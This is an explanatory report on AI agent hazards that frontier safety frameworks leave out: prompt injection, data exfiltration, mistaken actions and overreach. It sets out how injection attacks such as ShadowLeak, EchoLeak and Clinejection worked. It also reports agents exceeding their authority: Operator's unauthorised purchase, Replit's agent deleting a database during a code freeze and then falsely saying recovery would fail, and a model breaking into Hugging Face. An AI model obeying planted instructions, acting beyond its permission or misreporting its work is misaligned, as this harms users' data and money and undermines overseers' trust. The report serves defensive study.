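# AI agent hazards outside the capability categories of frontier safety frameworks

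## Agent products and what frontier safety frameworks decide

An agent product is software in which an AI model takes actions for a user through tools such as a web browser, a command-line terminal, a mailbox or a payment account. People use agents to book travel, sort mail, fill in forms, and write and run code. A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. These are mostly capabilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

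The hazards of agent products are usually smaller and more ordinary. An agent can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, send private files to the wrong person, or buy the wrong thing. Developers work on these problems mostly through product design, outside their frameworks. The division matters because a framework is where a developer publicly commits in advance to holding a model back.

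### From chatbot to agent

A conventional chatbot returns words and pictures, then waits for the user's next message. If its advice is bad, harm usually follows only when a person acts on it. An agent product removes that step. The user states a goal, such as a train ticket to Leeds for under £40, and the software sends it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model produces a short text instruction that names a tool and what to do with it (open this page, click this button), and ordinary software carries it out. The result, for instance the contents of the page, goes back to the model as text or sometimes as a screenshot. The model then produces its next instruction based on everything it has received so far. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software pauses for the user's input.

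*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent products and set four conditions for counting a system as an agent. The system must work with little oversight. It must pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without help. It must be able to change its surroundings, which required write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. It must also handle incomplete instructions. By contrast, the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry, which covers the ordinary chat service, gives the product's whole range of action as text and images returned to the user.

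A person typing into a chat window cannot always tell whether they are using a chatbot or an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single interface may now both answer questions and act on websites, so a user may not expect a request to have consequences in the world. Products also differ in how often they stop to check with the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, asks for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout, whereas the researchers found that Perplexity's browser agent Comet carried on by itself once a user had started it. Some business agents start without a user, when a new email arrives or a database changes.

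### How a framework works

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The frameworks vary in title (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework) and content, but a typical one has four steps.

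The developer first chooses which categories of capability to watch. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common choices across the industry. Some companies include other categories, such as harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind and insecure code at Cohere.

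The frameworks then set thresholds, which describe how capable a model has to be before the developer must act. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the higher Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. Both thresholds are based on a definition of severe harm, which for OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

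The developer then tests the model. The evaluations should show the most the model can do. A refusal would hide the ability testers want to measure, so they sometimes use a version trained not to refuse dangerous requests.

Safeguards are the last step. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires such safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

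A framework determination is a formal finding about whether a model has reached a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which brought a requirement for stronger safeguards.

People disagree about how firmly a framework binds the developer that wrote it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They criticised phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about significant steps such as pausing development. The law has begun to make frameworks somewhat more binding. California's SB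 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026 OpenAI responded to the California law and the European Union's Code of Practice with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force, and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

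### One launch, two tracks

Developers report much of their testing in a system card, the safety report they publish with a model or product. The system card for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, contains both ways of handling risk. ChatGPT agent combined two earlier products, one for carrying out tasks in a remote browser and one for long research reports. It added a terminal for running code and "connectors" to outside accounts such as Google Drive.

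OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers biology and chemistry under the heading "Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. But its previous models were already close to the High threshold, and the company reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model over it. As a precaution, it treated the launch as High and activated the safeguards for that level.

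The card covers prompt injection, mistaken purchases and leaked private data separately, under "Product-Specific Risk Mitigations". The outline below compares the two tracks.

| | Biology and chemistry | Injection, mistakes and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Heading in the card | Preparedness Framework | Product-Specific Risk Mitigations |
| The worry | The model helps a novice to create a biological or chemical threat | The agent follows an attacker's instructions, buys the wrong product or reveals the user's data |
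| Limit fixed beforehand | The High threshold, in the framework of April 2025 | None given |
| Finding | High, as a precaution | No overall finding; a list of mitigations and test results |
| Consequence | Safeguards to the High standard, as a condition of release | Safeguards that OpenAI selected for this product, some of which it said it might revisit |

OpenAI did work on the second track. It had human testers attack the agent in two areas, biological risk and prompt injection. It trained the model to ignore planted instructions and to ask before completing a purchase, and it switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract data from it. The card, however, gives no level of failure, set before the tests, at which OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch. The framework would have barred release if the biological safeguards had been insufficient, but a reader of the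 card cannot tell what would have happened if the agent had leaked data in twice as many tests.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Nobody can undo a pandemic, but a customer can usually return a wrong purchase, and OpenAI can quickly update the product's monitors and filters when it learns of a new attack. The case is weaker for leaked data, which nobody can make private again.

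OpenAI has changed its procedures since that launch. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. The company says it evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, taking into account what the model can access. Such reviews could in principle cover agent hazards that the framework's categories do not mention. The 2025 card is still useful for studying the division, partly because such documents are rare. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they examined.

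### Four hazards and the meaning of a governance gap

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. In an example from OpenAI, an attacker sends the user an email that tricks the agent into searching the mailbox for bank statements and sharing them.

That example ends in data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. This can also happen without an attacker. OpenAI considered the possibility that ChatGPT agent might type personal information into an online form when the user had not expected to share it.

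A consequential action is one that changes something outside the conversation, such as a payment, a sent message or a deletion. The hazard is that the agent takes one the user did not intend. The standard example is buying the wrong product, and here too the cause may be an attack or an error.

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user authorised, with no attacker involved. If a user asks for a comparison of flights and the agent books one, it has overreached, even if the flight was a good choice. In a far more serious episode, outside any consumer product, an OpenAI model targeted the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In August, the company was looking to develop its Preparedness Framework further.

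Misuse is a separate problem, in which a user asks an agent to do something harmful. OpenAI addresses it with usage policies and by training its models to refuse such requests.

For any of the four hazards, a governance gap would be a material risk for which no one has a binding duty to set a limit, test against it, publish the result or stop a release. The duty could come from a law, a contract or a commitment the developer has published. Voluntary work does not close a gap, however good it is, because the developer can stop doing it without breaking any promise. A successful attack does not show that a gap exists, since strictly regulated products fail too.

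In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard traces how OpenAI's treatment of persuasion risk changed. Persuasion was one of four categories in the first version of the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Version 2 dropped it, and OpenAI assigned the problem to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard accepts that this work was real but argues that it was discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no public record of how the company's thinking changed between versions. In May 2026 much the same risk returned, as "harmful manipulation", in the document that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the new laws. OpenAI did not make prompt injection a category in either version of the framework.

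*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI companies and large platforms have independently adopted similar controls for agents, but that governance lags behind the way agents are granted autonomy. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) adds that none of the agent products in its timeline launched under a binding standard specific to agents. It is mistaken, however, in claiming that current frontier safety policies contain no references to agents or agentic systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to "increasingly agentic" systems and lists long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, as an area for research. That passage is about agents that could cause a catastrophe, though, and not about smaller harms such as an agent emailing a bank statement to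 a stranger.

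## How agents come to leak data, spend money or act without permission

An agent that emails a user's bank statement to a stranger may have followed instructions that the stranger planted, confused two addresses, or sent the file to help finish the user's task, although the user never agreed to that. The same document leaks in each case, but attack, error and overreach have different causes, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

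### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Before each step, an agent's model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, all in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces prompt injection to this arrangement in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on where it came from. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to email the user's private data to someone, there is a very good chance that the model will send it.

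Developers can put labels around outside text and train the model to treat anything inside them as information rather than instructions. This can fail because the labels are themselves only text, and training only makes the model likely to treat the labelled text this way.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A poorly written website inserts visitors' text directly into its database commands, so a visitor can type a command and have the database run it. Programmers can guard against this by checking that the input has the expected form. In *EchoLeak*, a study of a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that such checks are unreliable against prompt injection because ordinary language has no fixed form to check. For example, "Send the report to Anna" may be an order to the agent or a line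 from an old email that the agent should only summarise.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its rules, for instance by giving a recipe for napalm. A jailbreak mainly embarrasses the AI company or harms whoever the user goes on to target, whereas a prompt injection harms the user. Willison complains that software developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because they don't see an AI company's embarrassment as their problem.

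A model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try, and sending another email takes the attacker almost no effort.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attackers could add direct orders to a Wikipedia article, and visiting agents would often obey. Newer models are less vulnerable to this, so attackers have turned to social engineering, the kind of manipulation that fraudsters use on people. They now write messages that resemble a routine request from a colleague. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, a request for an employee's address may be proper if it really comes from the personnel department.

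### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to send out the private data. An agent that lacks any one of the three features cannot be used to steal data this way.

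Many ordinary products have all three. A mailbox alone contains private data and untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, that combined all three in one tool. It could read public bug reports, which any stranger can write, open private code collections, and publish proposed changes, which could leak the private code.

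The outbound channel is the easiest part to overlook, because an agent can leak data without sending a message. When a program requests a web page or an image, the address can carry information. For example, a request for a page called "smith-12-london-road" delivers those words to whoever runs the website, even if no such page exists. An agent that can open links can therefore leak data, and so can a chat window that loads images automatically.

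Users often grant the access themselves. Menlo's *2026: The State of Consumer AI*, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, reported that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to their cloud storage and 20% to their financial accounts. Willison is particularly worried about people who connect tools from different makers, because each maker can fix its own product but none controls the combination.

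OpenAI describes attacks more broadly, as needing a "source", which is a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending data out and paying money are both sinks. This description covers attacks that the trifecta leaves out, since an attacker who wants a payment doesn't need private data.

Data exfiltration takes two forms, which OpenAI tested separately for ChatGPT agent. In one, the attacker targets data already in the conversation, such as a passport number the user has typed or a contract the agent has just opened. In the other, the planted instruction makes the agent fetch the data first, perhaps by searching a mailbox it had no reason to open. The second form can do more damage because it can expose anything accessible through the user's accounts, not only what the agent has already seen.

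In OpenAI's tests with the visual browser, which left out the product's other defences, the model resisted 78% of attacks on data already in the conversation and 67% of attacks that required it to fetch the data first. The scenarios also differed, so the results do not prove that fetching is the easier attack, but the extra steps clearly offered no great protection, even though they gave the model more opportunities to refuse.

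### One email from inbox to attacker

OpenAI illustrates socially engineered attacks with an email that researchers at the security company Radware reported to it in 2025. The researchers describe the attack in *ShadowLeak*. The email targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to their Gmail accounts.

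The attacker sends the victim an email that appears to be about a company restructuring but contains instructions to the agent, which can be invisible to a human reader. The victim's mailbox also holds a genuine message from the HR department with an employee's name and address. The victim triggers the attack by asking Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source on the company's process for new employees.

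The agent then reads both messages. Following the planted instructions, it takes the employee's name and address from the genuine message and opens a URL containing them, which sends them to the attacker's server. The agent does not ask for confirmation, and nothing on the victim's screen shows that data has left.

The victim's request was reasonable, but it brought the private data and the attacker's text together. The case falls somewhere between the two forms of exfiltration, because the victim had told the agent to read the mailbox, but the planted instructions made it pick out particular details and take them elsewhere.

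OpenAI reports that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing with this user request, while Radware claims its final method worked 100% of the time "in repeated tests". Neither company gives the number of attempts. They may have tested different versions of the email, since Radware submitted a more reliable one the day after its first report. Even a 50% success rate is high for an attack that requires only one email.

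Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI repaired it in early August and acknowledged it as resolved on 3 September, and The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* covered the repair. The attack was a demonstration, and neither company describes a theft from a real user. A real attack would have leaked the address of the employee, who had not chosen to use an agent.

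Radware stresses that the data left from OpenAI's servers, not from the victim's computer. An employer monitoring the office network would therefore have seen nothing unusual. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the danger look large, but its technical point is valid. The company also argues that the same method would work through other connected services, including shared documents, calendar invitations and workplace chat, though it demonstrated this only with Gmail.

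### Related flaws in other products

EchoLeak, the flaw that Reddy and Gujral studied, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. The attack again began with an email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the relevant documents and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker even though Copilot could not send email on its own.

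The security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counted about a dozen products in which researchers had already shown similar attacks, though many of those attacks required the user to click a link and EchoLeak did not. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration" in a working product.

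A flaw in ChatGPT allowed data to leak between accounts through a channel that was harder to foresee. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are closed-off computing environments that have no direct internet access and cannot contact containers from other accounts. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that researchers at Check Point found an internal service that all the containers could reach, where one account's container could leave notes that another's could read. The victim first had to use a prompt or open a shared conversation that the attacker had prepared. In the demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched data from the victim's Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session during one ordinary reply. OpenAI has closed that route.

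In 2026, researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent, with instructions hidden in an email. Manus warned its user about the instructions, but the researchers concluded that it had been trying to carry them out until a security check interrupted it. When they disguised the instructions more thoroughly, harmless test code from the email ran inside the agent's environment before Manus gave a warning. A user who saw only the warning could easily have thought that the agent had ignored the email. The flaw has since been fixed.

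Attackers can also imitate the user's command. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security published in July 2026. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click was genuine. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", Claude read them silently. Even a model that perfectly distinguished its user from a web page would have been vulnerable, because the fault was in the software that passed on the command.

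### Attacks that lead to actions

An attacker may want an agent to take an action rather than reveal data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. A language model that OpenAI had trained to find injections placed an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent.

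In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the account that Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, has on the social network X. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted on X, had automatically created the wallet, as it does for every X account that interacts with it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked its ability to make transfers, then posted a coded message to which Grok responded with a transfer instruction. Bankr treated the instruction as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB to the attacker.

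Estimates of the loss vary with the price of the currency. BeInCrypto puts it at about $150,000 to $174,000, and the summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts it at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said about 80% had been returned. A group from the currency's community called it theft and said the attacker had offered to return the money only after members obtained his personal details. The remaining 20%, about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's higher figure, was still in dispute.

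It is unclear whose money it was. Bankr said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account also controlled the wallet. An earlier version of Bankr ignored replies from Grok to prevent one AI system from passing an attacker's instructions to another, but its developers left out that safeguard when they rewrote the software. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* observes that the recovery depended on negotiation after the transfer rather than on limits set beforehand.

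Three months earlier, an attack on a coding agent had affected people who had never interacted with the agent that failed. Cline, which makes a popular AI coding tool, used a bot built on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that users posted on GitHub. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly described a weakness in this setup. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown person exploited it eight days later. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the attacker reportedly combined prompt injection with a weakness in Cline's automated build system to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of the tool.

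The attacker used the credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who updated. The version was available for eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, although some people may have downloaded it more than once. Cline withdrew the version and cancelled the credentials the same day. It said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. The known harm was therefore mostly the checking and cleanup that Cline and the developers who had updated had to do. An attacker with worse intentions could have distributed something harmful the same way.

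### Errors without an attacker

Suppose a user asks an agent for "more of the usual printer ink" without giving the model number. The agent takes the number from an old receipt or the shop's first search result. If the receipt is for a previous printer, the agent may carry out every later step correctly and still order the wrong cartridge. The user pays for it and may not be able to return it.

An agent can leak private details in much the same way. An agent with access to a mailbox may have read the user's phone number and home address. If a web form has fields for both, the agent may fill them in, because completing a form is normally part of doing the task well. The agent can't tell from the form that the user would have left the phone number blank. Even if the website is honest, the user has lost control of the number.

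OpenAI manually tested ChatGPT agent for this mistake on eight tasks with a high risk of accidental sharing, and it passed all eight. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that failed one such task in ten would still pass all eight about 43% of the time if the tasks were independent.

Published cases of plain error often come with little detail, perhaps because small mistakes seldom make the news. In one of the more serious cases, mentioned in Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, a bot built by an OpenAI developer misread a transfer request and sent a stranger its whole holding of a cryptocurrency, worth $250,000. The outlet attributes this to a coding error and mentions it only in passing, so it is weak evidence about how often models misread requests. It does show how much money a single misreading can lose when the recipient is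 a stranger and no bank can cancel the payment. In another serious case, described by the software blogger Jack Vanlightly, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user named Anurag Gupta while he was just trying it out.

### Overreach: access without permission

A user who gives an agent access to an account usually gives it more power than the task needs, because most logins do not separate permission to browse from permission to buy. The website can check the password, but not whether the user wanted the agent to place the order.

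In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Fowler explains that Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services. He did not consider at the time that the logins also let it use the credit cards he had saved there.

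Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one service, but the minimum order was $20. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator then switched to Instacart, stopped sending updates and bought a dozen eggs, which Fowler had not asked it to do. The eggs arrived at his door, and he paid $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

Operator should have asked Fowler to confirm before it paid. In his article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. "Mistake" fairly describes what happened inside the product, since a misread instruction could lead to either a bad purchase or an unauthorised one. But the two are different for the user. Someone who orders eggs accepts some risk of getting the wrong kind, whereas Fowler had asked for a price comparison and had no reason to expect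 a bill.

Agents can overreach even when their instructions are clear. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded.

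The false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a less experienced user might have believed it and abandoned data that was still recoverable. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options.

Lemkin lost time and, for a while, his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. The agent had been able to reach the live database because the product did not keep it separate from the development database. After the deletion, Replit began to separate the two automatically.

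Agents often overreach when they meet an obstacle. An agent chooses each step by how well it serves the goal, so when the direct method fails, it looks for another using the tools it has. If one of those tools can spend money or change a system, the agent may use it without permission. Operator's minimum order is a small example, and the Hugging Face episode of July 2026 is a much larger one. This behaviour is difficult to remove entirely because users want some of it. An agent that gave up at the first closed website would be of little use, but agents cannot reliably tell which workarounds the user would accept.

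### Attackers, reversibility and more capable models

Only prompt injection needs an attacker. Errors and overreach become more frequent as people give agents more tasks. How often attacks happen also depends on whether anyone finds them worthwhile, so a product can go months without an attack and then suffer many in a week once someone publishes a working method. The attack on Cline came eight days after Khan's disclosure.

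Broad authority nevertheless makes both attack and overreach more likely. OpenAI advises Atlas users against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. The same request also leaves the agent to decide which actions are needed. A narrower task reduces both risks but requires more work from the user.

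Whether a harm can be undone depends mostly on what the agent did and hardly at all on what caused it. A deleted database can be restored if someone kept a copy. A card payment may be refunded if the shop or the bank agrees, and a cryptocurrency payment if the recipient does. A user can explain a resignation letter, but the chief executive will still have read it. A data leak can't be undone. Users also have to notice the harm before they can act on it. Fowler's eggs arrived at his door within hours or days, while the victim of a silent leak may never find out.

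More capable models should make some attacks rarer, but a newer model is not necessarily safer against every kind of injection. OpenAI has seen crude injections become less effective as models improved, and it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent. In its 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent ignored 95% of irrelevant planted instructions in the visual browser, compared with 89% for the older Operator model based on o3. But it did slightly worse at protecting data already in the conversation (78% against 80%) and clearly worse when the attack required fetching the data (67% against 75%).

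Attackers benefit from better models too. OpenAI built its automated attacker from its own frontier models and expects it to improve as they do. This attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, which is possible only if the agent can complete tasks that long. New products also tend to give the model more tools. OpenAI warned that injections could have a greater impact on ChatGPT agent than on its predecessors because the new agent could use more tools at once. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully "solve" prompt injection, and compares it to scams aimed at people.

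The outlook is somewhat better for errors, at least per task, because a model that understands requests more accurately should buy the wrong cartridge less often. But users may respond by checking less and delegating larger purchases, so fewer mistakes may not mean smaller losses.

Overreach is the hardest to predict because better models may be better at recognising that a request for a price is not permission to buy, but they are also better at getting past obstacles, including in ways the user never thought to forbid. Fowler's agent, for example, could buy eggs without his permission only because it was capable enough to complete Instacart's checkout.

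## Why the frameworks' own tests leave these hazards out

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which AI capabilities to track in its Preparedness Framework. An agent that buys eggs without permission fails most of them, as do the known cases in which agents leaked data or paid the wrong person. Developers also built the tests in their frameworks to measure how much a model can do, and an agent that obeys a stranger's email has shown no new ability, because it already searches mailboxes and opens links for its user every day.

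### OpenAI's five criteria

The criteria first appeared in version 2 of the framework, in April 2025, and OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework in writing them. It tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path by which frontier AI could lead to a severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm;
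- severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who or what would cause the harm and how, ends in severe harm;
- net new: nobody using the tools of 2021, without frontier AI, could bring about the same outcome on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out that a capability counts only if it meets all five criteria. The threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One bot misread a request and sent $250,000 to a stranger, and a $250 billion loss would be a million times larger.

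The table applies the criteria to the four agent hazards, one incident at a time. The verdicts are an interpretation of OpenAI's wording, not OpenAI's own findings.

| Criterion | Prompt injection | Data exfiltration | Unintended consequential action | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Arguable: the hijacked agent might have access to a vital system | Arguable: leaked passwords could open the way to a larger attack | Arguable: an agent could make an error while running a vital system | Met: OpenAI already studies long-range autonomy as a route to severe harm |
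| Measurable | Fails: testers can count successful attacks, but the count does not track severe harm | Fails, for the same reason | Fails: error rates do not track severe harm either | Partly met: tests of autonomy exist, but OpenAI considers its threat models immature |
| Severe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Net new | Arguable: the attack is unusually cheap | Mostly fails: thieves could already steal private data in 2021 | Fails: people and ordinary software already bought the wrong things | Fails for a purchase; arguable for a long series of unsupervised actions |
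| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on what the attacker makes the agent do | Would be met if the harm were severe: nobody can make the data private again | Would often be met if the harm were severe: the user loses the money at once | Depends on what the agent does |

Severity rules out all four hazards, which settles the matter under OpenAI's rules unless many small harms can count together as one severe one.

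Getting the wrong printer cartridge is certainly not a net-new outcome, but prompt injection is a closer call. In 2021 a thief could already steal someone's email, usually by tricking the owner into giving up a password. The ShadowLeak attack required one email and no mistake by the victim. If cost is part of the outcome, as OpenAI's wording allows, the attack may be net new.

OpenAI's last criterion covers harm that is "instantaneous *or* irremediable", so a harm that people feel immediately can qualify even if someone could later repair it. Shopping errors are therefore not excluded just because customers can return things. A payment might meet this criterion because its harm is immediate, and a data leak because its harm can't be undone, but both fail OpenAI's overall test because the harm is too small.

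These criteria may soon change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to evidence that the Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and to the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased model. No new version appears to have been published in the following three months. OpenAI applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra on 1 September, although it had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

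Since one of the two causes was a model acting far outside its authority, a new version could well cover overreach more fully. There is less reason to expect it to cover mistaken purchases, which played no part in either event.

### Harms below the bar, and the case of persuasion

OpenAI says in a footnote to its definition of severe harm that its "safety stack", meaning its safety measures as a whole, addresses many risks below that level. It set the bar high so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. This is reasonable because a committee that also had to consider every wrong purchase would have less time for biological weapons. However, the footnote does not set limits for the smaller harms or name a body that must decide whether they are acceptable.

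The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contains some of the relevant rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which requires a model to understand what people intend and value rather than follow their words literally. An agent that buys eggs when its user asked for a price falls short of this. But the Model Spec describes a goal, which OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully meet, and a model can fall short of it without crossing a threshold that can stop a release.

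Persuasion is the best precedent for moving a risk out of the framework, since OpenAI gave its reasons when it dropped the category in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It pointed to its usage policies, its misuse investigations, the Model Spec, and its work on standards and state laws for showing where media came from.

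The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion partly needed a response from society but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". The first version of the framework had described a Critical level at which a model's content could persuade almost anyone to act, which would be hard to dismiss as a minor product risk. Zvi quoted a recommendation he had obtained from OpenAI's model o3 to restore persuasion at least as a research category. OpenAI uses that category for capabilities that do not yet meet the five criteria but that it wants to study further because they might contribute to severe harm.

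OpenAI could use much the same argument for prompt injection, because the company works on the problem elsewhere, individual cases fall below the bar, and part of the solution depends on websites, banks and other businesses. One difference is that OpenAI once published thresholds for persuasion, which let critics see what it had given up, but it never published any for prompt injection.

A framework can evidently include a risk that its developer does not yet know how to measure, which weakens one argument for leaving injection out. OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, but did not set capability levels for it. OpenAI called its approach exploratory and said that monitoring after release might suit the risk better than testing the model beforehand.

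### What a model can do and how often it fails

OpenAI tests a model at its highest settings, with the best available supporting software, to find the most it can achieve. It treats the result as a minimum because others may get more out of the model. Even if a model gives useful help with a weapon in only one attempt out of ten, that can matter a great deal, because a determined user can keep trying.

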